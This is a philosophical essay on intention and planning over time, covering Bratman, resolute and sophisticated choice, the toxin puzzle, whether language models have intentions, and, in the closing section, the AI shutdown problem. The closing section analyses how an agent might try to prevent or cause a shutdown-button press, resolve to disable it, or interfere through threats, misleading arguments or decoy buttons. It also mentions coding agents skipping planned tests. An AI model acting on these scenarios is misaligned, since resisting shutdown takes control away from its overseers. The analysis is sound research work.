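*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, challenges the order of events in Bratman's theory. According to the abstract, Bratman holds that an agent stops deliberating once it forms an intention, and only then starts planning, turning from choosing ends to choosing means. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, by contrast, an agent learns what its actions tend to lead to, then simulates sequences of them to estimate how good each available choice is. It can't evaluate an end without simulating the means, so it chooses both together.

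Suppose that in a two-stage choice experiment, option A leads to room X with probability 0.7 and to room Y with probability 0.3, while option B has the reverse probabilities. If the best choice in X pays 4 and the best in Y pays 8, A is worth 5.2 on average and B is worth 6.8. If the payoff in X rises to 10, A is worth 9.4 and B only 8.6. An agent that plans by simulation should therefore switch its first choice from B to A, even though only a second-stage payoff has changed. According to the abstract, studies of complex choices often find this kind of sensitivity to later payoffs.

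The 1988 paper suggests a reply, though Bratman has not given it himself. On this reading, the simulations in reinforcement learning are closer to what he and his colleagues call recipes than to adopted plans. An agent can simulate three holidays, down to the flights, before it intends to take any of them. Once it chooses one, the intention settles where to go but leaves open which hotel to book. Simulation also takes time, so an agent with limited time has to keep some of the results and needs a rule for when to simulate again, which is the same problem as when to reconsider an intention.

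This reply seems right about stability, but accepting it means giving up the claim that ends always come before means. People often choose a destination because they have found a cheap flight. The two-stage experiments show that agents look ahead before choosing, but not whether they keep to their choice afterwards. An agent can do both. The Sokoban network builds routes and selects among them in the same process, but its earlier selections still influence its later ones.

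### Whether language models have intentions

A BDI agent has intentions in at least a functional sense, because its designers gave it a place to store them. Nobody designed such a place in a language model. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes five typical features of human intentions. Two are that they can concern the near or distant future and that they can be more or less detailed. The other three bear most directly on commitment:

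- **Directive function.** A belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit the facts. An intention to put beer there should change them.
- **Commitment.** An intention settles the matter between conflicting desires, and it lasts unless there is good reason to reconsider.
- **Planning.** An intention raises questions about means and rules out other intentions that conflict with it.

Williams thinks a model's internal states may have some of these features and lack others, so the question may have no simple yes-or-no answer. He considers one candidate, the *function vector*, which represents a task the model has worked out from examples, such as giving the opposite of each word. It seems to direct what the model writes, and it is abstract because it applies to any word. But if the task ends after one word, commitment hardly has time to matter.

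Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhyme comes somewhat closer to an intention in Bratman's sense, because the model prepares for it with earlier words, which resembles choosing means to an end. However, there is no evidence that the model would keep the planned rhyme if given a reason to reconsider.

Agents that write down their plans have something more durable. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) treat coding agents as striking new evidence. These agents divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if these best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein say that, on this view, it seems natural to call a coding agent's current plan its intention.

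They also give several reasons for doubt. Users set the agent's goals, and each session starts without memory of the last. Training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of goals. They think the most serious problem is that small changes in wording can greatly change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the variation. They leave the question open.

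These doubts don't all count equally against intentions in Bratman's sense. An employee can form firm intentions about a task assigned by someone else, so it matters little that the user sets the goal. A lack of memory limits how long an intention can last, but an intention to finish a repair this afternoon only has to last until evening, and a plan saved in a file can last beyond the session. Sensitivity to wording counts more if it occurs within a session. An agent that drops its plan because a user rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning lacks the stability that Bratman requires.

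Part of the wider disagreement comes from different uses of the word "intention". In 2024, Ward and colleagues formally defined the intention *with which* an agent acts, meaning its reasons for a decision. An agent that decides step by step could have such intentions without having settled anything about its later actions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models can't plausibly have the intentions that give words their meaning. If they are right, a model's written plan has no literal meaning, but a program could still carry it out.

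Researchers also disagree about where to look for evidence of intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for examining a model's insides are too fragile to settle whether it has them, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour. But ordinary logs won't be enough to detect commitment, because they don't show whether a coding agent that skipped a planned step reconsidered it or forgot it.

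The weak-news test from the two-door example could be adapted to such an agent. Researchers could have it choose between two equally suitable software libraries, then give it a slight reason to prefer the other before it has written any code. A second agent would get the same information, including that slight reason, but would not have chosen yet. If the first agent kept its library much more often than the second picked that library, the earlier choice itself would be influencing the first agent's decision.

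## Plans that the agent will later prefer to abandon

In the proposed test with two software libraries, the agent has a reason to reconsider its plan because it learns something new. An agent can also reject its plan without learning anything, because its preferences change before it has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which each choice in a series seems to suit a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly.

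Suppose a student decides in September whether to skip a difficult course (stop) or enrol in it (continue). If she enrols, she decides in December whether to sit the exam (finish) or drop out (defect). She knows from the start how hard the course is, but by December she is tired and values the outcomes differently.

```

Value in     Value in

September    December
Start ─┬─ Stop                              5            –
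       └─ Continue ─┬─ Finish               8            2
                    └─ Defect               0            4
```

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling such a tree:

- A **myopic** agent makes the plan that looks best now and assumes it will carry it out. It continues, expecting to finish, and then defects.
- A **sophisticated** agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It foresees that it would defect, which makes continuing worth 0, so it stops.
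- A **resolute** agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would by then prefer something else.

A myopic agent in this sense may look many steps ahead, but it mispredicts its own future choices. Some researchers call it *naive* instead.

Agents can also bind themselves to a plan. Suppose the student can give up 1 unit of value in September to make dropping out impossible. The table gives the results, measured by her September values.

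| Agent | Without binding | Result | If it can bind itself for 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Continues, then defects | 0 | Declines, because it expects to finish anyway | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Stops | 5 | Pays and finishes | 7 |
| Resolute | Continues and finishes | 8 | Declines, because it will finish anyway | 8 |

Scoring the agents this way favours the earlier ranking. By her December values, a student who drops out does better than one who finishes.

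The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 3 to bind itself, because finishing yields 8 and stopping yields 5. An agent that is only sometimes resolute, finishing with probability *q*, expects 8*q* if it continues unbound. That is better than stopping when *q* is above 5/8, and better than the binding arrangement, which nets 7, when *q* is above 7/8.

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) treats a sophisticated agent's selves at different times as players in a game. The agent works backward from the last decision to a plan that none of these selves wants to change, so it will follow the plan even though nothing commits it to do so.

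The distinction also matters for working out what an agent wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models both naive and sophisticated agents to infer preferences from choices. Someone who saw the sophisticated student skip the course might conclude that she didn't value finishing it, although in September she valued it most.

### When foresight helps

The sophisticated student does better than the myopic one, but foresight doesn't always help. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies agents to whom immediate effort feels greater than the same effort later. Suppose immediate effort feels twice as great, and writing a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday.

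On Thursday, writing the report takes 1 unit of effort but feels like 2. The naive agent compares that 2 with the 1.5 units it would take on Friday, and waits. On Friday, the 1.5 units feel like 3, which is more than the 2.25 units the report would take later, so the agent waits again and ends up spending 2.25. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that it would delay again on Friday. It therefore compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report at once, spending only 1 unit.

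If the deadline is Friday, however, both agents wait and exert 1.5 units of effort. The sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour perfectly, but it makes the same mistake because immediate effort still feels twice as large to it.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if immediate costs feel *b* times as large, a sophisticated agent never incurs more than *b* times the lowest possible cost, while a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs, the naive agent always gets at least 1/*b* of the best possible total, but the sophisticated one may get an exponentially small share. In those cases, binding the agent by removing even a small fraction of its later options greatly improves the worst result.

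### The case for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) quotes McClennen's central idea that an agent can reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

Suppose that in December the student would value having skipped the course at 1. She then ranks finishing above skipping at both times, by 8 to 5 in September and by 2 to 1 in December. The sophisticated student still skips the course, because she can't trust herself to finish it. The resolute student takes the course and finishes it, which is better for her later self as well as her earlier one.

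The argument depends on how much she would value, in December, having skipped the course. If that value were 3, finishing would benefit only her September self, and her December self would just be obeying the earlier one. Jaffray calls this the dictatorship of the initial self and considers it only one possible form of cooperation.

The main objection to resolute choice is that nothing seems to make finishing rational once December arrives. By then the student has enrolled and can no longer skip the course, so the advantage of finishing over skipping gives her no reason to finish. She has to choose between 2 and 4. Jaffray acknowledges the difficulty and replies that an agent's successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other.

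The second part of this reply explains why the student would benefit in September from being someone who finishes, but not why she should finish in December. McClennen's defenders can answer that agents who judge every act separately will predictably do worse, sometimes by all their own rankings, and that this counts against judging acts separately. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should assess whole plans or only the options it still has. For someone designing an agent, the fact that the resolute design does better may be reason enough to choose it.

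### A million dollars for an intention

Finishing the course gives the student something they wanted in September, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a thought experiment in which carrying out the plan produces nothing of value.

A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

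Forming the intention to drink is harder than it first seems. You know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking can't change this. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink. Your son suggests binding yourself, for instance by signing away all your assets if you don't drink, but the contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hiring a hypnotist or making yourself forget the relevant facts.

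Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want to, just as they can't believe whatever they want to. An intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act. In the toxin case, the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it.

A perfectly resolute agent might still collect the money. It can't plan to intend to drink and then not drink, so its best plan is to intend to drink and then do so. It would drink the toxin with the money already in its account. Some see this as a strength of resolute choice, since the agent ends up a millionaire, while others object that the agent makes itself ill for nothing.

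### Bratman's answer and the reply to it

Bratman wants an explanation of why people should often keep to their plans that doesn't imply they should drink the toxin. Part of his answer is that a habit of not reopening settled questions is reasonable because it usually serves a person well. If the student has this habit, she may reach the exam without ever comparing 4 with 2. In that case she hasn't acted against a judgement that dropping out is better, because she hasn't made one.

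Bratman doesn't think the general usefulness of the habit makes it rational for her to finish if she does reconsider and sees clearly that dropping out is better. He compares this to an old objection to following moral rules for the sake of their good effects. Someone who keeps such a rule after seeing that breaking it would do more good seems to worship the rule.

Bratman also considers how the agent will look back on its choice once the plan is over. If it will be glad to have kept to the plan, and would regret having dropped it, it has a reason to resist a temporary change in preference. A student who will be glad in January that she sat the exam therefore has a reason to sit it. The person in the toxin case has no such reason, because they would keep the money either way and would not be glad to have made themselves ill.

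Applying the regret test requires a ranking that the decision tree doesn't include. If the student's December values reflect a passing mood, the test favours finishing. If she has permanently lost interest in the subject, she may never regret dropping out, so the test gives her no reason to continue. Resolute choice would have her finish in both cases.

Bratman read McClennen as claiming that a disposition's good effects can justify an act even when the agent has reconsidered and now prefers something else. He rejected this standard for people but suggested it might suit the design of artificial agents. A designer can choose the architecture that does best overall, but a person has to decide while seeing that another option is better.

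DeHelian and McClennen replied that McClennen had not argued for this. They maintained that his view, like Bratman's, guards against rule-worship, is consistent with the core of Bratman's theory, and gives no reason to hold artificial agents to a different standard from people.

This reply is easier to understand on the cooperative reading of McClennen, in which the later self does its part in an arrangement that serves both selves, rather than obeying a rule because it is usually useful. But this reading doesn't explain why the later self should do its part after it has received the benefit, and that question is equally hard for a person and a program. A designer can build an agent that keeps the arrangement without answering the question. This gives some support to Bratman's suggestion, but it shows only that building such an agent is useful, not that each of its acts is rational.

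### Why resolute plans are hard to compute

Agents normally solve a decision tree by *backward induction*, working out the best final choices first and then using those results to make the earlier choices. This is efficient because each part of the tree can be solved separately. It fails for resolute agents because their later choices can depend on parts of the tree they can no longer reach.

Jaffray shows this with an agent that dislikes betting on unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone tosses a coin and then draws a ball. Before the toss, with small amounts filled in, the agent can choose between two courses:

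- **Bet now.** It receives 1 dollar, plus 100 if the coin shows heads and the ball is black, or the coin shows tails and the ball is yellow.
- **Wait for the toss.** It can then bet 100 on red. Alternatively, it can receive 2 dollars plus 100 if the ball is black (after heads) or yellow (after tails).

The best plan is to wait and then bet on black after heads or yellow after tails. This plan wins the 100 dollars in the same cases as betting now and always pays 1 dollar more. Its overall chance of winning is known to be one in three, because the coin evens out the unknown mix. But once the coin shows heads, the chance of black is unknown, so the agent prefers to bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees this and bets now, which leaves it 1 dollar poorer in every case than the best plan would have.

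In a changed version of the game, betting before the toss pays nothing, and the alternative to red is black whether the coin lands heads or tails. Betting on black throughout has an unknown chance of winning, so the best plan is to bet on red throughout. A resolute agent that sees heads therefore bets on black in the original game and on red in the changed one, although its options after heads are the same in both. The games differ only in the bet before the toss and the options after tails, and the agent can no longer reach either.

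The obvious solution is to compare all complete plans at the start, but 20 decision points with two options each can give more than a million plans. Jaffray proposes a shortcut:

1. Give the possible events a set of probabilities and use ordinary backward induction to find the best plan for them. Repeat this with several other sets.
2. Discard any option that appears in none of these plans.
3. Work backward through what remains, comparing the surviving plans by the agent's real preferences and keeping each plan intact.

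This guarantees that no other plan would do at least as well in every case and better in some. An agent that only discards the hopeless options and then chooses freely at each step loses that guarantee, but it still avoids some mistakes, such as paying to return to a position it was already in.

In another version, each self accepts only a limited sacrifice. By the student's December values, finishing means sacrificing 2, the difference between 4 and 2. If she will accept that much, her September self can count on her to finish. If her limit is 1, no arrangement is possible and she should skip the course. The procedure calculates what a resolute agent would do, but it assumes this willingness to sacrifice rather than creating it.

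### How these distinctions apply to AI agents

The three kinds of agent differ only if their preferences conflict over time. An agent that maximises expected utility, keeps the same values and updates its probabilities correctly will still want to follow its original plan. But a language model's ranking of its options may change with the text it has just read. For example, a coding agent might plan to run every test before submitting its work but, after a long series of error messages, prefer to submit immediately.

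An enforced executor, such as CaMeL's interpreter, resembles binding. The planner's program controls the later steps, whatever a model would prefer by then. Binding has a price even when it costs nothing to set up, because it can also prevent useful changes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the university will withdraw credit for the course in November. Finishing would then be worth 0, and dropping out with a refund would be worth 5. By the September values:

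- A student who has paid 1 and can't drop out expects 0.8 × 8 − 1 = 5.4.
- A resolute student who planned to drop out only if the credit disappeared expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4.
- A bound student whose arrangement includes the same exception expects 6.4.

The last student is like an agent running a contingent plan. She does well only if someone foresaw the problem and wrote the exception.

An agent that reconsiders at every step, as in a ReAct loop, may be myopic, ignoring its own later choices, or sophisticated, taking them into account. A myopic coding agent starts a large rewrite because it expects to test everything afterwards. A sophisticated one expects to skip the tests, so it makes a smaller change that is safer to leave untested. Both can reconsider equally often, and a reader can't tell from a log of skipped steps whether the agent expected to skip them.

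Offering agents a way to bind themselves would help distinguish myopic, sophisticated and resolute ones. For example, researchers could let a coding agent give up some of its time budget to guarantee that it will run its final tests. If it usually skips the tests but declines the offer, it is probably myopic. If it accepts, it may be sophisticated, though it may also have learned that accepting such offers looks responsible. A resolute agent would decline and run the tests anyway.

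Resoluteness would have to be a disposition of the model itself, because a program that forces the model to finish is a form of binding. Training could perhaps produce it by rewarding agents for completing plans they are tempted to abandon. But an agent that always ran its tests after such training might only have learned to prefer testing. To show that it was resolute, researchers would need evidence that it preferred to skip the tests when it was time to run them, and ran them because it had planned to.

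### Backward induction and the shutdown button

The *shutdown problem* is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why this is difficult. In the first, an agent believes the button will be pressed with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. Its choice affects only these probabilities, not what happens once the button is pressed or left unpressed. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers no press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one.

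One of the six conditions is called Backward Induction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes it as an assumption about how agents choose over time and repeats Thornley's definition. He notes that some authors reject the principle, but he doesn't challenge it. The definition has two parts:

- For each action it could take now and each state that could follow, the agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step.
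- It uses these predictions to work out what its current actions would lead to.

This requirement is weaker than it sounds. The sophisticated student meets it, and so does the resolute student, who correctly predicts that she will finish. Even the myopic student can meet it, because the definition concerns the agent's own beliefs, and she wrongly believes that she will finish.

Resolute agents violate a different assumption. Before listing the six conditions, Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action if it strictly prefers another available one. The last step of his proof uses this to conclude that an agent that prefers to prevent the button from being pressed will try to prevent it. The resolute student violates the assumption in December, when she prefers to drop out but finishes anyway. An agent that had resolved to leave the button alone could likewise leave it alone while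 preferring to interfere.

The theorem doesn't apply to a resolute agent, even if we say that the agent prefers to keep to its plan and so never acts against its preferences. An agent with that preference cares whether it interferes with the button, which violates another of the six conditions.

Without Backward Induction, the proof as written fails, because nothing links trying to prevent the press to a 0.1 chance that it happens. The proof would work with the weaker assumption that the agent believes, for whatever reason, that its three options lead to equally good versions of the same two outcomes with different probabilities. The theorem therefore still holds for most agents that consider the consequences of their actions.

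Thornley says that an agent without Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and doubts that such an agent could be useful. This leaves out agents that follow a fixed rule about the shutdown button and look ahead everywhere else. But such a rule would have to cover every way of interfering, including threats, misleading arguments and decoy buttons. Thornley argues that nobody currently knows how to confirm that training has produced such a general aversion to interfering.

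The other two theorems don't use Backward Induction. The third concerns patience: under its conditions, an agent that would give up 50 discoveries now for 101 at the next step would also give up those 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent the 101. Because this result is about preferences, it can also hold for a resolute agent, which relies on its preferences when it chooses a plan.

Resoluteness therefore helps only if the agent adopts a plan to leave the button alone. An agent that prefers to keep running has no obvious reason to adopt such a plan, and if it resolves to disable the button, it will be harder to dissuade. A comment on the post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raises a similar worry about agents that choose among whole plans. Such an agent might follow a plan that guarantees the button will be pressed, or one that guarantees it won't, and stop its operators from changing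 the result.

People could give an agent a reason to plan to leave the button alone by inspecting its intentions and running it only if it has that plan. This recreates the toxin puzzle, with a software inspection in place of the brain scanner. The agent benefits from having the intention, but once it is running, it may gain nothing by following through. Under Bratman's regret test, it would then have no reason to leave the button alone. People could rely on an agent to keep to its plan only if it would also drink the toxin.

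Thorstad himself objects that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, so it may change what the agent prefers. He adds that an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad replies that imperfect agents may still care enough to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thorstad's argument works only if the agent reconsiders its plan when it receives the request, because an agent that treats the request as one more temptation to abandon its plan will keep working.
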